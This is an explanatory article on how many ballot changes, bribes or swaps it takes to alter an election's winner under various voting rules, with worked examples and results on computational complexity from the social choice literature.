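# How many votes must change to alter an election's outcome: minimum manipulation budgets in social choice

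## What is the minimum budget for changing an election's winner?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, and voting is its central case. In an election, the minimum budget is the smallest amount of change to the ballots that would produce a different winner, or a particular winner whom somebody wants. Researchers count it in ballots, in smaller alterations within a ballot, or in money, depending on what they assume about the person making the changes. The smaller the minimum, the fewer errors or bribes it would take to change the result.

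### Ballots and voting rules

An election has *candidates* (people or any other options) and voters, who each cast a *ballot*. In most of this literature, a ballot ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The full list of ballots is the *profile*. A *voting rule* takes any profile and returns a winner or, when candidates tie, a set of winners. The number of voters is n, and the number of candidates is m.

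*Plurality* gives one point to the candidate ranked first on each ballot and elects whoever has the most points. *Veto* gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last, so the candidate ranked last by the fewest voters wins. With m candidates, the *Borda* rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. These are all *positional scoring rules*, which assign a fixed number of points to each position and elect the candidate with the highest total. *Approval voting* does not use rankings. Each voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

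*Instant-runoff voting* (IRV), which some papers call single-winner STV or the alternative vote, works in rounds. Each round eliminates the candidate ranked first on the fewest ballots and transfers those ballots to their next surviving choice. The last candidate left wins.

Other rules compare candidates two at a time. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. There may be none, because it is possible for most voters to prefer X to Y, most to prefer Y to Z, and most to prefer Z to X. *Copeland's rule* gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and some fixed amount between 0 and 1 for each tie, and elects the candidate with the highest score. *Maximin* elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

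The rules can disagree badly about the same ballots. An example in Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues' *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), here with new letters for the candidates, has five voters and six candidates:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | P | R | Q | U | T | S |
| Voter 2 | Q | P | U | R | T | S |
| Voter 3 | R | S | Q | P | U | T |
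| Voter 4 | T | S | Q | U | R | P |
| Voter 5 | T | S | R | Q | U | P |

T wins under plurality, with two first places. Q wins under Borda, with 16 points to R's 15. R is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the other five by three votes to two, and so wins under maximin and Copeland. Q, R and U tie under veto, since no voter ranks any of them last. If every voter approved of exactly their top two, approval voting would elect S, whom two of the five voters rank last. Under IRV, S and U are eliminated first because they have no first places, and then P, Q and R tie for elimination with one each. R wins if P is eliminated, P wins if Q is eliminated, and Q wins if R is eliminated. So the number of ballots that must change to alter a result depends on the ballots, the rule, and sometimes how the rule handles ties.

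### The budget as a minimum

Take a voting rule r and a profile P, and settle which alterations to P someone may make and what each one costs. The minimum budget B is then the answer to an optimisation problem:

B = the least total cost of permitted alterations that turn P into a profile P′ for which r(P′) is the wanted result.

In the simplest version, B counts the altered ballots, however much each one changes. Finer schemes count each changed part of a ballot separately. B is 0 if P already gives the wanted result, and infinite if no permitted alteration can give it.

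The minimum budget depends on the result wanted, and Xia defines a separate minimum for each goal in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (2012). A *constructive* goal is to make a named candidate win. A *destructive* goal is to make a named candidate lose, no matter who wins instead. Someone who only wants to know how fragile the result is looks for the smallest change that unseats the current winner. When that change is measured by the number of altered ballots, the minimum is called the *margin of victory*, which *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) defines as the smallest k such that changing k votes can change the set of winners.

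If a rule always returns a single winner, the margin of victory equals the destructive budget against that winner. It also equals the lowest constructive budget among the other candidates, because when the winner loses, another candidate must win. The distinction between the margin and the destructive budget still matters when researchers draw ballots at random. The winner then varies between draws, and a candidate named in advance may have already lost, which gives a destructive budget of zero.

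### An example with 100 ballots

Suppose 100 people vote under plurality and A gets 50 votes, B gets 40 and C gets 10. A leads B by 10 votes. Moving one ballot from A to B shrinks the lead by two, because A loses a vote and B gains one. Five such switches leave A and B tied at 45 votes each, and with a sixth, B wins 46 to 44.

That is why the margin of victory under plurality is about half the gap in votes. If the gap is g votes, the runner-up needs g/2 switches, rounded up, to tie or pass the winner, and g/2 rounded down, plus one, to win outright. These numbers are the same when the gap is odd. For example, overcoming a lead of 11 takes six switches in either case.

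Adding new ballots is less efficient than changing existing ones, since a new ballot for B takes nothing from A. It takes 10 new ballots to bring B level and 11 to put B ahead. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) considers a practical case, lost ballots, in which it is useful to know how many additional ballots would change the result.

Whether B needs five or six switches depends on how ties are treated. Under the *co-winner* convention, a tie for first place is enough, so B needs five. Under the *unique-winner* convention, B must finish alone at the top, which takes six. Many papers instead break ties with a fixed order of the candidates. If that order is alphabetical, A wins when each has 45 votes, so B needs six switches; if the order is reversed, B needs five. Xia defines the margin through the set of winners, which gives five, because five switches expand the set from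 A alone to A and B. The number for the destructive goal also depends on the treatment of ties, since five switches stop A from winning alone and six stop A from winning at all.

Under plurality, the choice between the co-winner and unique-winner conventions changes the minimum budget by at most one ballot, because switching one more ballot from a tied rival to the favoured candidate breaks the tie. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2009) count a tie as a win by default and report that essentially all their results hold under either convention. The convention matters more when comparing exact numbers from two papers.

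Electing C takes many more changes. C trails A by 40 votes, but switching 20 votes from A to C would leave A with 30, B with 40 and C with 30, so B would win. The smallest change that elects C takes votes from both rivals, 17 from A and 7 from B. These 24 switches leave A with 33 votes, B with 33 and C with 34.

With 23 switches, C would have at most 10 + 23 = 33 votes. A and B together would have at least 67, so one of them would have at least 34. C could not even tie, so the constructive budget for C is 24 under every convention for ties. The margin of victory and the constructive budget for B are both five or six, so the budget for C is at least four times as large. The destructive budget against B or C is 0.

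These figures are for plurality, which counts only first choices. If the same 100 people rank all three candidates under IRV, C is eliminated first. The number of ballots that must change then depends on whom C's ten voters ranked second, even with the same first-choice totals. If all ten ranked B second, A and B tie at 50 votes each, and changing one ballot can elect either. If all ten ranked A second, A wins 60 to 40, and electing B outright takes 11 altered ballots.

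### Who makes the changes

The budget also depends on who is acting, because that limits which alterations are possible.

*Bribery*, in this literature, means that an outsider changes existing ballots at a cost, while the candidates and voters stay the same. The switches of five or six ballots from A to B are an example. The word does not imply wrongdoing. Faliszewski and colleagues treat bribes as payments and point out that a voter may be a piece of software with a price. In their basic model, bribed voters vote exactly as the briber tells them to, even against their own interests.

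In *control*, the election's organiser, whom researchers usually call the chair, changes the election's structure but not the ballots, for example by encouraging new candidates to stand or by keeping some people from voting (Faliszewski and Rothe, 2016, *Control and Bribery in Voting*). Brandt and colleagues trace an early case to a letter that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. The Senate had to choose between acquitting some prisoners, banishing them and putting them to death. Acquittal had the most supporters but fell short of a majority. A senator who favoured harsh punishment then withdrew the proposal of death, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won, so the budget was one deleted candidate.

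In *coalitional manipulation*, a group of voters change their own ballots to elect a candidate they all prefer to the current winner. Suppose that everyone who voted for C in the plurality example prefers B to A. A's voters have no reason to help B, and B's voters already vote for B, so only C's ten voters can help. Each one who switches to B narrows A's lead by one vote, and if all ten switch, A and B tie at 50 votes each. If ties go to B, the smallest successful coalition therefore has ten members, twice the five votes a briber must change. If B must win outright, no coalition is large enough and the budget is infinite.

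Some papers define coalitional manipulation differently. The honest voters' ballots are fixed, and the problem is to find the smallest number of additional voters who could elect a chosen candidate by coordinating their votes. In the example, this is the same calculation as adding ballots for B, so the answer is again 10 or 11.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that elect a single winner from three or more candidates. If every candidate can win under such a rule and no single voter dictates the result, then for some combination of voters' preferences, a voter can get a better outcome by misreporting their own.

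### Easy and hard budgets

The budget for a plurality election is quick to find. Faliszewski and colleagues give a procedure simple enough to follow by hand. Each step moves one ballot from the current winner to the favoured candidate, and the procedure stops when the favoured candidate wins. In the example, with C as the favoured candidate, it stops after 24 moves. It never takes more moves than there are ballots.

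An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. Theorists generally consider such algorithms workable. Exhaustive search does not run in polynomial time. There are more than 10²¹ ways to pick 24 of the 90 ballots that A and B hold between them, so trying each one is impractical even in an election this small.

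For some voting rules, nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Computer scientists explain why using *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence. The problem of whether 24 altered ballots can elect C is in NP, because anyone given the altered ballots can recount them. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

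The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to do this that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, in the sense that either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe no fast algorithms exist. If they are right, no algorithm for an NP-hard budget problem is fast on all inputs. An algorithm may still be fast on most real elections, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

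NP is a class of yes-or-no problems and a budget is a number, so researchers work with two versions of the same task. The *optimisation* version is to find the smallest k that works. The *decision* version fixes k and is to determine whether changing at most k ballots can bring about the wanted result. Anyone who can solve the decision version can also solve the optimisation version by repeatedly halving the range of possible k. With 100 ballots, they would try k = 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, and need at most seven trials. The two versions are therefore either both easy or both hard.

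When the exact minimum is impractical to compute, an algorithm may still find a budget close to it. An algorithm with an *approximation factor* of 2 always returns a budget that is large enough to change the winner and at most twice the true minimum. If the minimum is 24, such an algorithm might return 24 or 40, but never 49.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) brought these ideas into voting theory in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They started from the negative result of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and suggested that a rule might be manipulable in principle but too hard to manipulate in practice because of the computation required. Their manipulator is a single voter who knows all the other ballots, so in effect they studied whether a budget of one ballot is enough.

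For plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland, a simple procedure determines whether a voter can make a favourite candidate win. The voter ranks the favourite first, then fills each lower place in turn with any candidate who can be put there without overtaking the favourite. If no candidate fits, the favourite cannot win. The procedure fails for a variant of Copeland's rule that uses a tie-break from chess tournaments, adding up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten. Under that rule, ranking the favourite first can also raise rivals' scores, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved the voter's problem NP-complete. The same three researchers began the corresponding study of control in 1992.

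Work on bribery came later, with Faliszewski and colleagues presenting an early version of their paper at an artificial intelligence conference in 2006. To their surprise, they had found no earlier work on how hard bribery is to compute. Their problem is to decide, given the candidates, the ballots, a favoured candidate p and a budget k, whether changing at most k ballots can make p a winner. Research on the margin of victory arose instead from the need to check electronic counts against paper records, because officials can inspect fewer ballots when the margin is large. Xia notes that when the minimum is hard to compute, that is good news for someone worried about bribery but a problem for an auditor, who needs the number before the checking can start.

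## How should the cost of changing a ballot be measured?

Counting altered ballots assigns the same cost to every alteration. Swapping the bottom two candidates costs one unit, as does reversing the whole ballot. Winning over a lifelong supporter of A costs the same as winning over someone who can hardly choose between A and B. Researchers have refined the count by giving voters different prices and by charging separately for each part of a ballot that changes. The choice of measure affects the size of the budget, and the cheapest plan under one measure can be expensive under another.

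### Paying for whole ballots

The simplest refinement gives each voter a price for changing their ballot, however much it changes. The budget is then the lowest total price of any set of voters whose new ballots could elect the favoured candidate. If every price is 1, the budget is again the number of altered ballots.

Prices can change which voters the briber should approach. In the plurality election with 50 votes for A, 40 for B and 10 for C, suppose that A's supporters ask for 3 units each and C's supporters for 1, and count a tie as a win. Moving five of A's supporters to B ties the two candidates at 45 votes and costs 15. Moving all ten of C's supporters to B ties them at 50 and costs only 10, although it changes twice as many ballots.

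Voters can also differ in weight. Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, and American states have different numbers of votes in the Electoral College. A voter of weight w counts as w identical ballots that can only change together. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example in which the heaviest voter is the wrong one to bribe. Under plurality, A has two supporters of weight 4, B has one of weight 5, and the favoured candidate P has one of weight 2. Bribing the voter of weight 5 takes P to 7, but A still has 8. Bribing one voter of weight 4 takes P to 6, ahead of B's 5 and A's 4. The minimum budget under plurality is quick to compute when voters differ only in price or only in weight, but NP-hard to compute when they differ in both.

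All these models assume that a voter, once paid, will submit any ballot the briber wants. This describes outright vote buying fairly well. It also fits a case that Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) mention in *Swap Bribery*, where someone bribes officials for access to ballots already cast, because rewriting a whole ballot is then hardly more work than altering one line.

A briber may also want to avoid suspicion, and paying more people to vote for the favoured candidate, P, makes it more likely that somebody will notice. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore define *negative bribery*, which forbids paying anyone to vote for P. The briber can only move votes from strong rivals to weak ones. In the 100-ballot election, B then needs ten ballots moved from A to C to tie with A, twice as many as when A's voters can switch directly to B.

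### Paying for parts of a ballot

Changes to an approval ballot can be measured by counting the marks added or removed. Turning a ballot that approves A and B into one that approves only C takes three changes. Faliszewski and colleagues consider a version in which each change has its own price, since a voter may be more willing to give up one candidate than another. The minimum budget is quick to compute because the briber can plan which marks to add for the favourite separately from which to remove from rivals. Counting whole ballots instead makes the problem NP-hard.

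*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) applies a similar idea to Copeland's rule. Each voter has a table that records which candidate the voter prefers in every pair. A *microbribe* reverses one entry in one voter's table, and the budget is the smallest number of reversals needed to change the outcome. In ordinary bribery, the briber buys a voter's whole table "in bulk".

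A table of this kind need not come from a ranking. If a voter ranks X above Y above Z and a microbribe reverses only the entry for X and Z, the voter now prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The paper defends such cycles with the example of Bob, who is often in a hurry. He will wait a little longer for better food, so he prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner. But he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant because the difference in waiting time is too great. Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher who devised a version of Copeland's rule, also accepted cyclic preferences. Most elections with ranked ballots do not allow them, so microbribery needs a further restriction to apply there.

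### Paying for swaps

The most general scheme for ranked ballots sets a price for every ranking a voter might submit. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 rankings, too many to list for each voter. Elkind and colleagues instead put prices on *swaps*, which exchange two adjacent candidates on a ballot. Each voter v has a price function π_v, where π_v(x, y) is the price of moving y above x when x is directly above y. Ten candidates then require only 90 prices per voter. In *swap bribery*, the budget is the lowest total price of a sequence of swaps that makes the favoured candidate win.

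Only neighbours can change places, because exchanging two distant candidates would also change their order relative to everyone between them. A briber who wants a particular new ranking may therefore have many routes to it. Finding the cheapest one turns out to be easy. Call a pair (x, y) *inverted* if the old ranking has x above y and the new ranking has y above x. Then:

cheapest cost of turning the old ranking into the new one = the sum of π_v(x, y) over all inverted pairs (x, y).

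The cost cannot be lower than the sum of the inverted pairs' prices. Swapping two adjacent candidates changes the relative order of only those two, so each inverted pair must be swapped at least once, at its own price. Since no price is negative, further swaps cannot reduce the total.

The briber can reach the new ranking by swapping each inverted pair once and swapping nothing else. As long as the rankings differ, some adjacent pair on the ballot is inverted. If none were, the new ranking would keep the first candidate above the second, the second above the third, and so on to the bottom, so the two rankings would be identical. Swapping an adjacent inverted pair corrects its order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Repeating this step removes the inverted pairs one by one until the ballot matches the new ranking.

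Suppose a voter ranks X > Y > Z and a briber wants Z > X > Y. The inverted pairs are (X, Z) and (Y, Z). Let the swap prices be π(X, Y) = 1, π(Y, Z) = 2 and π(X, Z) = 5. X and Z are not adjacent at first, so the briber swaps Y and Z for 2, giving X > Z > Y, and then swaps X and Z for 5, giving Z > X > Y. The total cost is 7. The briber could instead start with the cheaper swap of X and Y, and go through Y > X > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > Y > X before reaching Z > X > Y. That route costs the same 7 for the inverted pairs, plus 1 for putting Y above X and whatever it costs to put X back above Y.

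When every swap costs 1, the formula counts the inverted pairs. This number is the *swap distance*, or Kendall tau distance, between two rankings. It is 2 in the example and 3 for a complete reversal of a three-candidate ballot.

Counting swaps can favour quite different changes from counting ballots. Suppose that ten people rank four candidates as follows, and the rule is plurality:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
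|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | D | C |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 1 | B | A | D | C |

Suppose A has five first places, C has four and B has one, and a briber wants C to win outright. Changing one of A's ballots to put C first is enough, since C then leads A by five to four, so the budget in ballots is 1. But C is last of four candidates on that ballot, so moving C to the top takes three swaps of adjacent candidates. Swapping A and B on two of A's ballots takes only two swaps and doesn't move C. A and B then have three first places each, and C wins with the original four. One swap is not enough, because C is last on every ballot that does not already have C first. A single swap could at most take a first place from A, leaving A and C tied, so the budget in swaps is 2.

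Swap prices suit voters who would make a small change more readily than a large one. Elkind and colleagues also describe using them to correct errors. If the submitted ballots contain random mistakes, an authority might look for the true winner by changing the ballots as little as possible. The main assumption is that prices add up, so the price of putting Y above X does not depend on what else has changed on the ballot. The model therefore cannot represent a voter who agrees to one swap for a small favour and then resents being asked for another.

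### Promoting one candidate

A campaign may not be free to choose the cheapest swaps, because spending C's money on promoting B, as the two-swap plan does, could look unethical to C's supporters. Elkind and colleagues therefore define *shift bribery*, in which the campaign can only move the favoured candidate upward and the other candidates keep their relative order. For each voter, a function ρ(i) gives the price of moving the favoured candidate up i places. Moving the candidate zero places is free, moving further never costs less, and moving beyond the top of the ballot has an infinite price.

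In the ten-voter election where every swap costs 1, shift bribery does not allow swapping A and B. The campaign has to move C up three places on one of the ballots that rank C last, so the budget rises from 2 to 3.

Shift bribery is a special case of swap bribery. If moving the favoured candidate up one place costs 3 and moving it up two places costs 4, the equivalent swap prices are 3 for passing the first rival and 1 for passing the next. Every swap that does not lift the favoured candidate gets a price above the budget. Shift prices can also be flat. For example, a visit that wins a voter over completely might cost the same however many places the candidate rises. For Borda, the minimum shift budget is NP-hard to compute, but a fast algorithm finds a sufficient budget at most twice the minimum.

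### Limiting how far a ballot may move

Some voters will not stray far from their honest ranking, however much they are paid. Dey quotes two reasons from earlier work by Svetlana Obraztsova and Edith Elkind. If other people may see the ballot and roughly know the voter's opinions, a small lie is less likely than a large one to damage the voter's reputation. A voter with ethical qualms may also find it easier to accept a lie that moves only a few candidates.

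Dey (2019), in *Local Distance Constrained Bribery in Voting*, gives each voter i a price and a distance limit δ_i. The briber must keep the total price within the budget and each bribed voter's new ballot within distance δ_i of the old one. Ordinary swap prices cannot represent this limit. Suppose a voter ranks X above Y above Z and will make up to two swaps for free but refuses a third. If every swap has a price of zero, the complete reversal Z, Y, X is also free, although the voter would never cast it. Raising the price of any one swap to prevent the reversal would also block some ballots that the voter would accept.

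Dey measures the distance between ballots in three ways. Swap distance is the number of pairs of candidates that the two ballots rank in opposite order. Footrule distance adds up the number of places each candidate moves, and maximum displacement is the largest of those moves. Changing X, Y, Z to Z, X, Y gives a swap distance of 2, a footrule distance of 4 and a maximum displacement of 2. Reversing the ballot to Z, Y, X gives 3, 4 and 2. A limit of two swaps therefore allows the first change but not the second, while both changes are the same size under the other two measures.

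A limit of one swap per ballot still allows the two-swap plan for C in the ten-voter election, but it rules out lifting C from last place to first. It also makes the constructive budget for D infinite, because D never ranks above third and so cannot gain a first place. Yang, Shrestha and Guo, in *How Hard Is Bribery with Distance Restrictions?*, combine a distance limit with a cap on the number of bribed voters. Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rey (2019), in *Generalized Distance Bribery*, use weighted versions of the swap and footrule distances to represent different kinds of influence over voters. Small limits do not necessarily make the briber's problem easier to solve. For Borda, maximin and Copeland, Dey proves that it is NP-complete even when each ballot may change by only one swap and the briber's budget is unlimited.

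### What if nobody knows the prices?

In most real elections, nobody knows what price each voter would accept to change their ballot. Voters may not know their own price, and those who know it have a reason to exaggerate. A budget computed from made-up prices could be badly wrong.

One reply is to interpret prices more loosely. Faliszewski (2008), in *Manipulation of Elections*, suggests that a price may measure how hard it is to persuade someone to join a coalition. A campaign can estimate this from past canvassing and use one estimate for a group of similar voters. This makes the model easier to apply, but the answer still depends on how accurate the estimates are. Estimation is less of a problem when the voters are software agents, whose prices may follow directly from the goals their designers gave them.

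*Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Swap Bribery* (Dorn and Schlotter, 2010) bounds how much a briber can overspend by ignoring the prices of swaps. Suppose that every swap costs between 1 and δ, and that t is the fewest swaps that would elect the favoured candidate. Every successful plan then costs at least t, and a plan with exactly t swaps costs at most δt. A briber who minimises the number of swaps therefore spends at most δ times the minimum budget. If prices lie between 1 and 3 and t is 20, the minimum budget is between 20 and 60, and the 20-swap plan costs at most 60.

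Dorn and Schlotter apply this bound to *k-approval*, the rule that gives one point to each of the top k candidates on a ballot. They show that the smallest number of swaps can be computed quickly, but computing the exact budget can be NP-hard as soon as swaps have two slightly different prices. The bound holds for any rule. It works well when prices vary moderately, but is of little use when some voters would change their ballots for almost nothing and others would refuse any offer.

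The objection hardly matters to someone checking a count for errors. They want to know the number of wrong ballots or misplaced candidates, so each one can be given a cost of 1.

### Rules that elect the candidate with the smallest budget

Some voting rules use budgets of this kind to choose the winner. In 1876 the mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule for elections that may have no Condorcet winner. A candidate's *Dodgson score* is the smallest number of swaps, across all ballots, that would make that candidate a Condorcet winner. The candidate with the lowest score wins. In *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe compare the score to edit distance, the smallest number of operations that turn one string of symbols into another.

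H. Peyton Young proposed a similar rule in 1977. *Young's rule* elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner already exists, that candidate needs no changes, so both rules elect them.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010), in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, construct an election with 29 voters in which the choice of operation decides the winner:

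| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | B | C | A | D |
| 8 | C | D | A | B |
| 8 | D | B | A | C |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | D | B |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |

A loses to each of the other three by 13 votes to 16. B loses only to D, by 11 to 18. C loses only to B, by 10 to 19, and D only to C, by 9 to 20. There is no Condorcet winner. The smallest number of changes that would make each candidate one is as follows:

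| Candidate | Swaps | Ballots removed | Ballots replaced | Ballots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

B wins under Dodgson's rule and Young's rule, but A would win if the rule counted replaced or added ballots. A narrowly loses three contests and needs two more votes in each. Replacing a ballot that ranks A third gains A a vote against two rivals, so three replacements are enough. A swap gains a vote against only one rival, so A needs six swaps. B loses only to D and needs four more votes in that contest. Ten ballots rank B directly below D, so four swaps are enough, and B would also need four replacements.

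Measuring cost by the number of added ballots gives the maximin rule. Suppose s of the n voters support a candidate in its worst head-to-head contest. Its opponent there has n − s supporters, so the candidate needs n − 2s + 1 new ones to win. New ballots that rank the candidate first help equally in every contest, so the same number is enough to win them all. The candidate with the largest s, who is the maximin winner, therefore needs the fewest added ballots.

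With unit prices, a candidate's Dodgson score is also an upper bound on the swap budget under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, because that many swaps are enough to make the candidate a Condorcet winner. The budget can be lower than the score. Under maximin, A wins the 29-voter election with 13 votes in its worst contest, while B gets 11 in its own worst contest. Moving B above D on three ballots raises B's figure to 14, so B wins outright after three swaps, one fewer than its Dodgson score.

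### How hard these winners are to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that deciding whether a candidate's Dodgson score is at most k is NP-complete. A suitable list of swaps can confirm that a score is low. Confirming that a candidate has won also requires showing that no rival has a lower score, and there is no known form of short evidence that can always show this.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that the winner problem for Dodgson's rule is complete for *parallel access to NP*, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could submit one list of NP questions and receive all the answers together. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and no problem in the class is harder. The algorithm asks whether each candidate's score is at most k, for every relevant k, then works out the scores from the answers and compares them. Rothe, Spakowski and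 Vogel (2001) proved the same result for Young's rule in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*. Removing ballots is harder to plan than adding them because it matters which ones are removed.

Computing a candidate's score can be harder than finding the winner. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) shows this for ballots that only divide the candidates into two groups, as approval ballots do. Such an election always has a candidate whom no rival beats head to head, so winners are quick to find under a version of Young's rule that requires only this, but computing a losing candidate's score is still NP-hard.

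*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* lists cases in which the winner under Dodgson's rule is easier to compute, including elections with few candidates or few voters. It also lists a variant by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn, who wanted to fix a defect in Dodgson's and Young's rules. Copying every ballot the same number of times should not change the winner, but under these rules it can. Fishburn's example for Dodgson's rule has only seven voters and eight candidates. His variant copies every ballot q times, divides each score by q, and takes the limit as q grows, which in effect allows a fraction of a ballot to change. Rothe and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the winner under this version of Dodgson's rule in polynomial time.

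### Voting as a search for the nearest agreement

Dodgson's rule is an example of *distance rationalisation*, which defines a voting rule using a set of *consensus profiles*, in which the right winner is beyond dispute, and a distance between profiles. The rule elects whoever wins in the consensus profile nearest to the actual ballots. For Dodgson's rule, the consensus profiles are those with a Condorcet winner, and the distance is the total number of swaps.

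Other choices produce other rules. Suppose consensus means that every voter ranks the same candidate first. If the distance is the number of altered ballots, the result is plurality. In the 100-ballot election, unanimity for A takes 50 changes, compared with 60 for B and 90 for C. If the distance is the number of swaps, the result is Borda, because lifting a candidate to the top of a ballot takes one swap for each Borda point the candidate missed on that ballot. A stricter consensus requires all the ballots to be identical. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explain that this consensus, combined with swaps, gives *Kemeny's rule*. The rule elects the top candidate in the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots.

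Young's rule is harder to fit into the scheme, because a distance must be the same in both directions and the reverse of removing a voter is adding one. Tommi Meskanen and Hannu Nurmi had claimed that Young's rule elects the candidate who can become a Condorcet winner with the fewest altered ballots. Elkind and colleagues refuted this by constructing the 29-voter election, where removing voters favours B but replacing them favours A. They called the rule that counts replacements the *voter replacement rule*, and devised a more complicated distance that does produce Young's rule.

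Almost any rule can be fitted to some distance if the choice of distance is free enough. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) objects that a distance can be defined from the difference between two elections' outcomes, regardless of how much their ballots differ. Fitting a rule to such a distance does not justify the rule. A common response is to allow only *votewise* distances, which measure the change on each ballot and add up the results, as counts of swaps and altered ballots do. This restriction matters, because Elkind and colleagues report that no votewise distance produces IRV. But a votewise distance can still produce a badly behaved rule. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) traces the trouble with copied ballots, in both Dodgson's rule and the voter replacement rule, to the combination of a votewise distance with a consensus defined by head-to-head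 majorities.

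## When can the exact budget be computed quickly?

Under plurality, when all voters count equally and cost the same, the exact budget is easy to compute by hand. Fairly small changes make the task NP-hard, such as giving voters both weights and prices or letting them approve three candidates instead of one. The difficulty can be in choosing whose ballots to change or what to put on them.

### Plurality

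The plurality procedure repeatedly moves a ballot from a current winner to the favoured candidate, P. It is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best-looking step at each point and never undoes one. Greedy procedures often miss the best plan, so this one needs a proof that it finds the minimum budget.

Suppose that some plan with k changed ballots works. Giving a changed ballot to anyone but P never helps, so we can assume that P gains k votes, whichever ballots change. The only remaining choice is which rivals lose those votes. Taking each ballot from the rival who is leading at the time lowers the highest rival score as far as k removals can, so this greedy choice works too.

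The same reasoning gives a formula. Let s(c) be the number of votes for candidate c. After k changes P has s(P) + k votes, and any rival above that number must lose the excess. The budget is therefore the smallest k for which

the sum of max(0, s(c) − s(P) − k) over all rivals c is at most k.

In the 100-ballot election, A has 50 votes, B has 40 and the favoured candidate C has 10. The sum is 24 when k is 23 and 22 when k is 24, so the formula gives a budget of 24, as before.

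Veto works the same way in reverse. The briber repeatedly picks a voter who ranks P last and has that voter move the candidate who currently has the fewest last places to the bottom instead.

### Weights or prices, but not both

When voters have weights, a briber may gain by buying a heavy voter or one who supports the leader, but always starting with either kind can take more bribes than necessary. Buying the heaviest voter fails in the earlier example, where A has two voters of weight 4, B has one of weight 5 and P has one of weight 2. Starting with the leader's voters is a mistake when A has nine voters of weight 1, B has one of weight 8 and P has one of weight 1. Buying B's only voter ties P with A at 9, while a briber who starts with A's voters needs at least two bribes.

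Faliszewski and colleagues repair the procedure by fixing a number r in advance. After the bribery, no rival may have more than r, and P must have at least r. For any given r, the plan is easy to find. The briber bribes the heaviest voters of each rival above r, one by one, until that rival has r or less. If P still has less than r, the briber then bribes the heaviest remaining voters. The budget is the smallest number of bribes over all values of r.

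Trying every r would take too long if the weights had many digits. But the briber takes a rival's heaviest voters first, so they need to try only the totals that some rival could be left with. In the first example, these are 8, 4 and 0 for A, and 5 and 0 for B. With r = 8, P needs six more points, which takes two bribes. With r = 5, A has to lose one voter, and that bribe alone lifts P to 6.

If voters have prices instead of weights, the briber can try every final vote total r from 0 to n for the preferred candidate and compare the costs of buying the cheapest voters needed to win with that total. In the 100-ballot election where A's supporters ask for 3 units each and C's for 1, electing B costs 60 − r units for any r between 45 and 50. The cheapest choice is therefore r = 50, which requires buying only C's supporters.

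When voters have both weights and prices, choosing the cheapest option in the first step can raise the total cost. Suppose A has one voter whose weight and price are both 10 and another whose weight and price are both 7. B has a voter of weight 10 who costs a million, and P has no voters. Since B's voter is too expensive to buy, P needs a weight of at least 10. The cheapest way to bring A down from 17 to 10 is to buy the voter who costs 7. P then has only 7 and must also buy A's other voter, for a total cost of 17, when buying only that other voter for 10 would have been enough.

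No procedure will be fast on every such election unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this with *Partition*, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers adding up to 2S can be split into two groups that each add up to S. They turn any such list into an election between candidate P and one rival, C. Each number s becomes a voter who supports C and whose weight and price are both s. The budget is S.

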